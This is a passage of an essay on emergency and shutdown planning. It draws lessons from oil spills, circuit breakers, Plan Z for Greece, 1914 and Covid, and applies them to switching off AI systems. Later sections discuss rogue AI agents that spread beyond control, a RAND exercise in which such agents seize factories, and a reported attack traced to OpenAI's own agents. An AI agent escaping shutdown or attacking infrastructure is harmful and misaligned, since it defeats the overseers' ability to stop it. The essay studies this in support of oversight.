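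It is less clear how often this happens. Guillén complains that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents make things worse. In parts of the book, organisations write the plan, file it and carry on as before. Towards the end, they become less vigilant, miss chances to learn and neglect prevention because they think they could cope with a failure. Guillén suspects the second account is right but wants better support for it. Clarke's cases show that plans were unrealistic, but not what the organisations would have done without them. The oil companies might have shipped just as much oil from Alaska with no plan.

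The best reply to Clarke is that plenty of planning works, which he accepts. Guillén notes that Clarke's book reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. A plan may reassure people because it is good. In practice, people need to tell good plans from falsely reassuring ones, and the oil spill plans suggest some signs to look for.

| What to check | Working plan | Symbolic plan |
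|---|---|---|
| Source of the performance figures | Drills or past emergencies of similar size | Smaller or easier emergencies |
| Limits | Planners name emergencies they could not handle | Planners claim to cover everything |
| People and equipment | The organisation already has them | Planners assume they will turn up |
| Tests | A test can fail, and failures change the plan | Tests follow a script or never happen |
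| Ordinary work | Managers delay or refuse some activities | Nothing changes |

A hospital could write a symbolic plan without meaning to. Suppose two consultants sort 20 referrals by hand on a quiet afternoon, and the planners conclude that the department could manage without its AI tool for two weeks. The planners would be repeating the oil industry's mistake of scaling up from an easy case. Outsiders who see only what an organisation publishes, as Guidelight did when it scored AI developers, will struggle to check anything in the table except the stated limits.

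Plans that organisations rewrite after an accident need the same checks. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents too, because they are written to prove that somebody in authority has done something.

### When a working fallback makes its owner careless

A fallback that works can still do harm if it protects only its owner. Suppose the failure of an AI system would cause a loss of 100 to the organisation using it and another 100 to outsiders, such as patients. Taking care, for instance by auditing the system's decisions, costs the organisation 3 and cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 1%. The organisation then builds a fallback that would reduce its own loss in a failure to 20 but leave the outsiders' loss at 100. For simplicity, the fallback itself is free.

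| Situation | User's expected cost | Outsiders' expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, care | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No fallback, no care | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Fallback, care | 3.2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Fallback, no care | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |

Without the fallback, care costs the user 4 and carelessness costs 6, so the user takes care. With it, care costs the user 3.2 and carelessness only 1.2, so the user stops auditing. The total expected cost rises from 5 to 7.2, although it would have fallen to 4.2 if the user had kept auditing. This moral hazard leaves the user better off by 2.8 and outsiders worse off by 5.

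Care cuts the chance of failure by five percentage points, so spending 3 on it pays off for the user only if a failure would cost the user more than 60. The user would still have taken care if the fallback had left it with a loss of 70. A regulator could also let the user keep the better fallback but require the user to pay 50 towards outsiders' losses after a failure. A failure would then cost the user 70, so the user would go back to auditing.

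Taking less care is sometimes reasonable. If the fallback also cut the outsiders' loss to 20, the total would be 3.4 with care and 2.4 without it, and auditing would be a waste of money. An insurer whose staff can take over urgent requests within the hour protects its patients as well as itself. But a hospital that can quickly return to manual sorting still needs the audits, because the switch does nothing for patients whose letters the tool has already misjudged.

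Insurance provides the best evidence on whether people behave like this, because a policy, like a fallback, reduces what its owner loses in a disaster. The evidence from floods and other natural hazards is mostly reassuring. In *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017) used surveys from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. They looked at both long-term measures to reduce damage and short-term preparations for an emergency, according to Wharton's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017).

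A single survey could miss people who buy insurance and only later become careless. Hudson and Berghäuser (2022), in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures*, interviewed German households affected by the 2013 floods 9, 18 and 45 months after the damage. They checked whether insured households added protection more slowly, planned less of it, or failed more often to carry out their plans. They found no moral hazard overall, and insured households tended to have more protection than uninsured ones.

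This may be because cautious people buy both insurance and flood barriers, which would make a small reduction in care among the insured hard to see. The study also began with 1,652 households and ended with 227. All of them had recently been flooded, which gives people a strong reason to take care whether or not they are insured.

The exceptions fit the worked example quite well. Hudson and Berghäuser describe economic experiments by Mol and colleagues that varied the *deductible*, the part of a loss that the insured person still has to pay. High deductibles produced no moral hazard, but low ones encouraged it, and it was more likely when damage was more probable. Two American studies they review had mixed results. One found that insured people prepared less for floods but did not cut back on longer-term measures to reduce damage. A study of German businesses, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's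 *Researchers from University of York Report Details of New Studies and Findings*, found no strong sign of moral hazard in the precautions firms had already taken, but after 2005 insurance may have reduced their intentions to do more after a flood.

Public aid does not seem to make people careless either. Austria has a government fund for disaster victims, while Romanians and the English have less access to such aid. Yet in a survey, 45% of Austrians had made structural changes to protect their homes, compared with 23% of Romanians and 19% of the English (InsuranceNewsNet's *Before the flood*). This is weak evidence, because the three countries differ in many other ways, and Austrians may have more frequent floods.

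Organisations that use AI may be more prone to moral hazard than these households. A flood destroys things that money can't replace, and most of the damage is to the owner's own home, whereas a company with a good fallback may lose very little from a failure that badly hurts its customers. The insurance studies are a good reason not to assume that every fallback will make its owner careless, but they did not cover cases where outsiders bear most of the loss. A regulator could check whether fallbacks make organisations less careful by comparing how often they audited their AI systems before and after building one.

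### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock market *circuit breaker* halts trading after prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to think. China introduced one in January 2016, after a turbulent year. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7%.

Prices hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, they fell to the 7% limit in seven minutes. On 7 January this took one minute, according to DW, and the whole session lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect". Investors sold faster as the index approached the limit because they feared being unable to sell afterwards.

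Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this can happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimist borrows to hold more shares. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. With a breaker, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls from its opening value *S*₀ to (1 − *α*)*S*₀, where *α* is 0.07 for a 7% limit.

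If the price kept falling while the market was closed, the optimist couldn't sell and might be unable to repay the loan. The optimist must therefore repay all loans by the time the market closes, and the price has to fall until the pessimist is willing to buy the shares. At that moment the pessimist's opinion alone sets the price, however little money the pessimist has. The optimist expects this and starts selling earlier, which pushes the price towards the limit.

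The effect can be large when optimists hold nearly all the wealth, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the optimist thinks a share is worth 100 and the pessimist thinks it is worth 90. If the pessimist has half the wealth, the price is 95 without a breaker and 90 at the moment of closure, a difference of 5. If the pessimist has only a tenth of the wealth, the price without a breaker is 99, so the difference is 9.

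In the model, when prices are far above the limit that triggers a closure, the breaker barely changes their chance of reaching it. As prices get closer, the breaker raises that chance more and more, until they are almost certain to reach the limit with or without the rule. A regulator who sets the limit using prices from years without a breaker will therefore underestimate how often trading will stop. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it set a threshold for suspending an AI system using records from before its customers knew about the threshold. The breaker does help in the model by making very large price swings within a day less common.

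Chen, Petukhov and Wang later tested the model with Hao Xing (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trades from 2013 to 2020 in contracts that follow the main US share index. As the index approached a limit, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and people traded more. This fits the model, but some of it would probably happen anyway, because news bad enough to bring the market near the limit also makes traders nervous.

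The best evidence against a magnet effect comes from the United States in March 2020, when trading paused four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The US market pauses for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall, and closes for the day after a 20% fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. After the pauses, the index reached lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, so it did not seem to be drawn to either limit. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the pauses.

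Both groups represent the exchanges that run circuit breakers. Three of the four pauses also came within six minutes of the market opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to act before the market hit the limit. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, the only one that closes the US market for the day, because it had no data on it.

The disagreement is partly about design. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so after a halt at 5%, traders knew that a small further fall would end trading for the day. The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997, when its market paused after a fall of 4.5%, reopened, and closed early less than an hour after the first pause began. The industry later agreed that the limits had been too low and too close together, and that this may have added to the selling. China's rule therefore shows only that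 a badly placed threshold can make things worse.

A vaguer rule would give traders less to act on but would also make it harder for them to plan. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for regulators, since simple, transparent rules are appealing but can create bad incentives. Chen advises setting wider limits in markets that normally move a lot, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. A rule for stopping an AI model could likewise combine several signs of danger, so that customers cannot predict from a single number exactly when they will lose access.

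### Buying chips before a ban

People can also weaken a restriction by preparing for it. News reports in 2023 described Chinese technology companies rushing to order AI chips from the American company Nvidia because they expected the US government to tighten its export controls. If a company needs 1,000 chips a month and learns six months in advance that sales will stop, it can double its orders, have 6,000 spare chips when the ban begins, and carry on as before for another six months.

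Companies that stockpile chips before a ban delay its effect, in this example by exactly as long as the notice they received. Unlike traders, who can cause a trading halt by selling early because they fear one, the companies do not cause the ban, although officials who notice their orders may bring it forward.

Customers can't store up access to an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, but with a few weeks' notice they could rush through their most demanding work or save enough of the model's answers to train another model. A developer that withdraws a model because of a dangerous ability should therefore give less notice than one that is only retiring an old product. Hospitals would need more notice, so a developer could warn safety-critical customers early and limit their extra use of the model before it is withdrawn.

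### The secret plan for Greece

Officials can also hide the plan to try to stop people from acting early. In 2012 Greece was close to leaving the euro for a new currency that would have been worth much less, so anyone with savings in a Greek bank had good reason to withdraw them in euros first. If enough people did, the banks would collapse and Greece would have to leave. Spiegel (2014), in *Inside Europe’s Plan Z*, reports that Greeks withdrew more than €3 billion on 15 June alone, and that at that rate the country would have run out of banknotes within a day or two.

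Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank until November 2011, had forbidden any discussion at the bank of Greece leaving the euro because he feared that even hinting at an exit could cause one. As a result, when the leaders of Germany and France suggested that month that Greece should hold a referendum on staying in the euro, nobody had planned for a vote to leave.

In January 2012, about two dozen officials at the European Commission, the central bank and the International Monetary Fund began work on what they called Plan Z. One participant said they never put it into a single document or exchanged emails about it. They also kept it from Greek officials. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, asked the head of the Commission whether a plan existed but turned down his offer to show it to her. Her officials worried that if they had it in writing, they could be forced to give it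 to the German parliament.

Whether to write such a plan depends on how likely it is to leak. One participant in Plan Z argued that a company's board would prepare for an event with a chance of only 10%. Suppose an exit has that chance and would cause a loss of 100 without a plan, or 70 with a secret one. The expected loss is then 10 without a plan and 7 with the secret plan. But if the plan leaked and the resulting panic doubled the chance of an exit, the expected loss would be 14. With these numbers, writing the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 43%. Trichet's ban makes sense if he thought a leak was more likely than that.

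Suppose officials could instead publish the plan and rehearse it with the Greek authorities, which would cut the cost of an exit to 60. If publication raised the chance of an exit from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would be 9, lower than with no plan but higher than with a secret one. Publishing would be the best choice only if it kept the chance of an exit below about 11.7%.

Greece stayed in the euro, so nobody used Plan Z, but it may still have influenced events. Many of the people who worked on it saw it partly as a way to show politicians who favoured pushing Greece out how difficult that would be. German officials told Spiegel that Merkel heard it would be almost impossible to get 17 governments to agree on an exit in secret. She decided against the risk after her advisers disagreed about what an exit would do. Their disagreement could explain her decision without the plan, so this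 evidence suggests a pre-crisis effect but doesn't prove one.

Officials revived the work in 2015, when Greece again came close to default. *The EU Had to Plan for Worst*, by Dendrinou and Varvitsioti, describes a 157-page document that referred to Greece as Albania. The planners expected Greece to have no new physical money for the first two weeks and no proper banknotes for at least eight months. They also saw that Greece would soon need another bailout, which an exit was supposed to avoid.

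The Greek government had its own secret plan, which its former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis says only five or six people knew about (Protothema's *Varoufakis*). The German finance ministry circulated a paper threatening Greece with expulsion, according to *Who was planning a coup* (Strohschneider 2016), which Varoufakis republished on his own website. Greece could not easily threaten to leave in reply, because showing that it was ready would have frightened its own savers. A plan that so few people knew about was also unlikely to persuade anyone that the country could manage a change of currency.

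Secrecy is therefore most useful when the people who hear about a plan can cause the emergency by protecting themselves. A hospital that practises working without its AI tool does not make the tool more likely to fail, so it has little reason to hide the practice and can use the practice to put pressure on the supplier. A supplier that is short of money is more like a Greek bank, because customers who learn that a large hospital group is preparing to leave may leave too, and the lost revenue could put it out of business.

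A secret plan is also more likely to be a fantasy document, because few people can point out its mistakes. The people who wrote Plan Z could not ask Greek officials whether its steps would work in Greece, although those officials would have had to carry out many of them. A government that has to hide its plan for shutting down an AI system could show the whole plan to an independent reviewer and test parts of it under another name. For example, a hospital could practise sorting referrals by hand during a power-cut drill.

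## How assumptions about feasibility and alternatives limit choices

In 2011 Europe had no plan for a Greek exit from the euro because Trichet had forbidden his officials to discuss one. Usually no ban is needed, because managers who think an option could never work don't spend money on it or ask staff to practise it. After a few years, this neglect makes the option unworkable.

The hospital could fall into this loop with its referral tool. Suppose its managers believe that consultants could no longer sort every letter by hand, so they write no plan for doing so and fill the consultants' time with clinics. Three years later, a new manager asks for a trial of hand sorting, and the consultants are slow and out of practice. This is partly a result of the old managers' decision, though it seems to prove them right.

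A cheap trial at the start could break the loop, even if the managers expect it to fail. Suppose they think training, which would cost £200,000, has only a 10% chance of making manual sorting workable. They also see a 50% chance of losing the tool, in which case a working fallback would save £1 million. If training works, it saves £500,000 on average, but a 10% chance of that is worth only £50,000, so they turn it down. Now suppose a week's trial with a few consultants would cost £10,000 and show whether training would work. If it would, the hospital could train everyone and come out £300,000 ahead on average after paying for the training. A 10% chance of that is worth £30,000, three times the cost of the trial. The trial is worth running unless the managers are more than about 97% sure that training would fail.

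The opposite error is to assume that stopping is easy. Suppose managers believe that the supplier's previous model could take over within an hour, so losing the tool would cost only £100,000. Because leaving looks cheap, they extend the tool to five more departments. Each extension really adds £300,000 to the cost of losing it, bringing the total to £1.6 million. If a fault could cause £10 million of harm, they will plan to stop when its probability reaches 1%, although the true threshold is now 16%. They will probably discover their mistake on the first morning of a shutdown, whereas managers who wrongly think that stopping is impossible may never discover theirs, because they never try.

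### The Kaiser's request

In 1914 Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen had devised its war plan as head of the General Staff. The plan was to send seven of Germany's eight armies against France first, with the main attack going through Belgium, and then to turn on Russia. German planners had also kept a plan for deploying mainly in the east, but they dropped it in 1913. That was a reasonable way to save effort if they thought France would always join a war against its ally Russia.

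On 1 August 1914, the German ambassador in London reported that Britain would guarantee France's neutrality. According to HistoryNet, Kaiser Wilhelm II called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who was already carrying the signed mobilisation order, and told him to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". Each corps needed 280 trains, and the arrangements had taken a year to complete. He said that an army sent east without those arrangements would be a disorganised mob with no supplies.

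Moltke had not asked Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway department and would have known. Staab heard about the conversation only after the war, took it as an insult, and published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. His department had practised rerouting trains every year. But Staab was defending his reputation and never had to prove his claim, and an army also needs food, ammunition and orders when it gets off the train. HistoryNet blames Moltke for not telling the Kaiser that an eastern plan existed. By then that plan was more than a year out of date, so Staab could have started from it but would still have needed a new timetable.

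Moltke had another reason to refuse. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he warned the Kaiser that the French could attack the Germans from behind. Sources disagree on whether they would have. HistoryNet says that France did not want a war. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), quotes the second most senior French general, who wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion strategically. If Moltke was right about France, even a perfect eastern timetable would have left Germany exposed.

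The missing plan did not decide the outcome, because the ambassador had misunderstood and there was no British offer. Once a telegram from the British king made that clear, the Kaiser told Moltke to do what he wanted. Still, the episode shows how the loop works under pressure. The planners had not prepared for a war against Russia alone because they thought it too unlikely. When the Kaiser thought he had the chance to fight one, Moltke gave the lack of preparation as a reason not to try.

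### Whether the timetables caused the war

Some historians go further and argue that the plans drove Europe into war. A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to back away but that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

The argument depends on the German plan's need for speed. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, and it had to use that lead to defeat France first. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited shortened that lead. Once Russia began to mobilise, the German generals had a reason to demand war immediately, even if the diplomats were close to a settlement.

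Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short talks that might have succeeded, but he denies that the military machinery took politicians by surprise. The Russian government approved its first preparations on 24 and 25 July knowing that they might provoke Germany, and tried to keep them secret for that reason. German generals pressed for action largely because they found out about these preparations.

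He also points out that the timetables had little diplomacy to interrupt until the armies began to move. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, thought for most of July that Russia was bluffing. He changed course only on 29 July, when he learned that Russia was partly mobilising, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept negotiations. The military steps that made war more likely also persuaded him to look for a way out. A critic who imagines the crisis without the mobilisations therefore cannot assume that the negotiations would still have taken place.

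Governments also set military advantage aside for political reasons. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, they gave up some of the benefit of a sudden strike so that their own people would see the war as defensive. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an incident. Leaders who could do that were not bound by a schedule. Herwig states in *The Marne, 1914* that no war plan caused the war, and *War Planning*, a history of the plans, describes anxious, poorly informed people who improvised major changes at the last minute.

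Trachtenberg's critics in the same exchange, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put much more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they expected Russia to become too strong later. If he is right, the timetables explain even less, since Germany would have looked for a war without them. On either view, the plans made waiting riskier and left fewer alternatives, but the evidence that they caused the decision to go to war is weak.

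Germany's neglect of the possibility of a long war may have mattered more. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes a growing belief in Europe that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Yet Trachtenberg cites research showing that Moltke feared a long, exhausting war, and that some General Staff studies had concluded that destroying the French army was unachievable. Germany made almost no economic preparations for a long war and spent only 3.5% of its national income on defence. One explanation, from the historian Niall Ferguson, is that its political system could not raise more. Planners can therefore keep relying on an assumption they doubt if the alternative looks politically impossible.

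### What Britain did not prepare before Covid-19

British pandemic planners made a similar assumption about what they could not do. The UK government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 with influenza in mind. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that official plans described widespread deaths as "inevitable". The plans were meant to manage the casualties rather than prevent the disease from spreading.

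If nobody can stop a disease from spreading, a government has little reason to build a system to find infected people and trace their contacts, and needs hospital beds, medicines and space for the dead instead. Baroness Hallett's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic published its first report in July 2024. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, it found that nobody had held exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns before the pandemic. Planners had not considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as the first step.

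Starting late can rule out an option such as contact tracing. Suppose new infections double every three days, and a country has 20 a day when it first notices the disease. A team that can trace 20 cases a day might contain it. But if the country needs a month to recruit and train that team, new infections double ten times, to about 20,000 a day. An official who looks at the figures then will correctly conclude that tracing cannot work, but may wrongly assume that it never could have.

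When the virus arrived, the UK lacked an adequate system for testing and tracing. The government stopped routine testing in the community on 12 March 2020 and ordered a national lockdown on 23 March. The lockdown was untested, so ministers could not draw on a rehearsal to predict how people would respond or what closing schools would do. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says in her statement on the report that the government neither applied nor adapted the 2011 strategy, and eventually abandoned it. Ministers could disregard the plan rather than accept the spread of the disease, but they could not quickly create the laboratories and tracing teams that nobody had a reason to build under that plan.

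Some experts dispute the popular summary that Britain prepared for flu and got Covid. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that this claim made little sense to him. The most charitable version he could offer was that the strategy used against SARS, a coronavirus outbreak in 2003, would have been better than the one used against the 2009 flu pandemic. In another reaction collected there, an expert said the plans were unfit even for flu because they never considered holding back the wave of infections until vaccines were ready. On this reading, planners misjudged what a response could achieve more than which virus would come.

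The inquiry's first report is strong evidence about Britain's pandemic preparations. It draws on more than 200 witness statements and 68 witnesses at public hearings, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024). But it covers the period from June 2009 to 21 January 2020, before the main decisions, so it is stronger evidence that officials lacked a tracing system than of how much one would have improved their choices. A system built in 2015 might have been too small, or later governments might have cut it. Even so, building one would have given Britain an option in February 2020 that it lacked.

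### Whether AI can be switched off

Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, argues that organisations should control the AI agents they can, even though a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" (IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*). He compares such a switch to shutting down the internet worldwide. He is right about a universal switch, but people often make the broader claim that nobody could switch off a dangerous AI system.

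The claim is too broad to use in planning, because whether it holds depends on which system someone wants to stop, where it runs, who gives the order and what else would stop with it.

| What someone wants to stop | Who could do it | How feasible it is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's referral tool | The hospital | Easy | Consultants' time |
| A model that runs on its developer's computers | The developer, perhaps under orders | Hours, as with Fable 5 | All its customers lose it |
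| An agent that can change models | Whoever controls the computers running its software | Easy on one machine, hard with copies elsewhere | Other work on those machines |
| A model that people have downloaded | Each owner separately | Nobody can guarantee it | Honest users lose it first |
| Agents spread across the world's networks | No single organisation | No reliable method known | Severe damage to services people need |

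The agent in the third row is harder to stop than the model it uses. Thinh Nguyen, the law professor who pointed out that an agent can change models, told USA Today that someone has to shut down the harness, the software that directs the agent. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can run on several computers at once. Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee success. A guarantee is a very demanding standard, though. An organisation that stops nine copies out of ten may prevent most of the harm, or almost none if the last copy can spread again.

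RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that a country might in principle take quickly and alone: setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI against the dangerous one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of them is reliable and that all of them could do catastrophic damage to everyone else. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it covers only these three options. The findings are a good reason not to count on a last-minute rescue, but they are not evidence against stopping a system earlier, while it still runs in one place.

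Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates emergencies in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. In the first case, *C* in the stopping rule is high, but fallbacks or better switches can lower it. In the second, an order to stop averts none of the harm, however low *C* is. Money is then better spent beforehand on limiting what an AI system could reach or damage, as Gruetzemacher recommends. A planner who wrongly assumes that a stop is impossible will not look for ways to lower *C*.

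As with contact tracing, a measure that could contain an AI incident at first may be useless days later. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Without a threshold, officials may still be deciding whether they have an emergency when it becomes too late to stop the system. Somani and colleagues recommend shared definitions, clear steps for raising the alarm and regular training exercises.

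Judgements about political feasibility need the same care. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds in January and February 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical as the study went on. Participants in this kind of survey usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again, so the experts may have become more sceptical because they saw better arguments or because they wanted to agree with the group.

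The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. So far they have been right about Congress, which has passed neither kill-switch bill. But the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on existing export rules. A company that had assumed the government would not shut down a model without a new law would have had no plan for it. Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling, because people have little reason to draft the details of a law that experts think will never pass. Developers who assume that their rivals will never pause may reason the same way.

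### Four rehearsals of an AI emergency

RAND also tested what people would want to do in such an emergency. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same tabletop exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The 50 players, 11 to 14 per session, were seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

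The players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories. They again had to recommend what to do.

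The players' first problem was that the right response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but they would need China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

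In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down the affected machines but did not know how. They doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. To shut down only the riskiest systems, it would need to know which ones were in use, who made them and how to reach those companies quickly, including some abroad. Players had no list of the infrastructure most in need of disconnecting and little idea how disconnecting it would affect the people who relied on it. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a channel to China set up in advance. Another priority was a detailed response plan, but players said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

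These gaps closely resemble, on a national scale, those of the insurer that does not know where it uses AI. Most could be closed with ordinary paperwork, such as a list of systems and a set of phone numbers, so the players' doubts about shutdown were partly doubts about work that somebody could do now. Backup systems cost much more, but they help no matter who the attacker is. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life. If so, a country would use its backups repeatedly, which strengthens the case for them.

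### What an exercise can reveal

Exercises expose assumptions well because they make people act on them. An official can believe for years that the government would "shut down the affected systems", then discover when a facilitator asks that nobody knows which systems those are. Different groups can also find different gaps. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phone and internet links that everyone planned to use.

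An attack in July 2026 supported one of the players' concerns. Hugging Face, the target, did not know who was responsible until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Unlike the agents in the exercise, however, these had not spread through the world's infrastructure, and their developer could stop them.

The scenario also determined some of the findings. Many players thought an effective response to the AI agents might be almost impossible, but in the scenario, the agents were already everywhere. Their conclusion is reasonable within the story, though it is not independent evidence that a real outbreak would get that far. Agreement among four groups that read the same scenario is also weaker evidence than agreement among four groups that read different ones.

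Exercises can leave the most important assumption untested. British officials rehearsed for pandemics, but a rehearsal that assumes the spread cannot be stopped tests only how well hospitals and mortuaries cope. Testing the assumption itself requires a scenario in which it is false. A hospital could hold one drill in which the supplier's older model takes over as planned, and another in which the older model has the same fault as the model it is meant to replace.

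The results of shutdown exercises also have to reach the people who decide. The German railway staff practised changing their timetables every year, but Moltke did not consult them before telling the Kaiser on 1 August 1914 that the army's deployment could not be changed. A minister who sends a deputy to every exercise may likewise rule out a shutdown without asking the staff who have practised it.

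Even a well-designed exercise is a poor guide to how people will behave under pressure. RAND's sessions lasted two hours and required no preparation. Nobody lost money, faced a lawsuit or had to explain to a hospital why its systems were down. That may make players bolder than they would be in office. Vermeer's point that people who hold a switch may have no reason to use it barely applies when using it has no real consequences. Players could also be slower to act than they would be in office, because with no real casualties to think about, they can wait for better information. Only about a third of the players had worked in government, so most were guessing how officials would think.

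RAND used the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans people would ask for, which is a better use of them than forecasting. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future sessions some of what the first groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. They could extend this to shutdown by giving half of the groups, chosen at random, a tested way to stop particular systems. If those groups ordered a stop sooner, that would suggest the lack of this capability had delayed the others. If they hesitated just as long, the obstacle would more likely be uncertainty about the cause or fear of the consequences, and a better way to stop the systems would not be enough.

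Someone would also need to track what participants do when they return to work, because Smith and colleagues report what people said they needed, not what their agencies did afterwards. If an agency sent staff to an exercise in May and by December had a list of critical systems that similar agencies lacked, that would be some evidence that the exercise changed behaviour before a crisis. The best test of conduct under pressure is a drill with real consequences and little warning. The hospital could switch off its referral tool one morning, with a clinician ready to restore it if patients were at risk, and measure how long managers take to cancel their first clinic.

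## Whether pause commitments guided AI developers

In 2026, AI developers had to decide whether to pause with real money at stake, unlike players in an exercise, who lose nothing by ordering a stop. Some of the developers had set out years earlier the conditions under which they would pause. Comparing those commitments with their actions is the closest thing so far to a field test of an AI contingency plan.

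### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

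Test results would trigger a pause. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power behind it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, warnings would start at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, leaving time to stop before 600.

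If a warning came before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be overcautious, it could write better tests and then resume. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

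Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners during one. Customers would keep a service and Anthropic would keep an income. But Anthropic did not say how long a pause it could afford. If a developer spends $1 billion a month and earns $800 million, a reserve of $1.2 billion would pay for a six-month pause. If customers left for a rival's newer model and revenue fell to $600 million a month, the same reserve would last three months. A developer that took the promise seriously would hold more cash or sign shorter computing contracts long before any pause. The promise would then change its behaviour before a crisis, but the policy did not require Anthropic to show outsiders its finances.

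The evidence on hiring is better. At the UK's AI safety summit, a few weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic reported that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. It wanted staff to expect that a missed safety deadline would delay training and products. The plan explains the hiring well, but so do other causes, since a fast-growing company would have hired security staff anyway and Anthropic was recommending its policy to governments at the time. Still, by February 2026 it had ASL-3 protections in force, so it had prepared for a level that would otherwise have required a pause.

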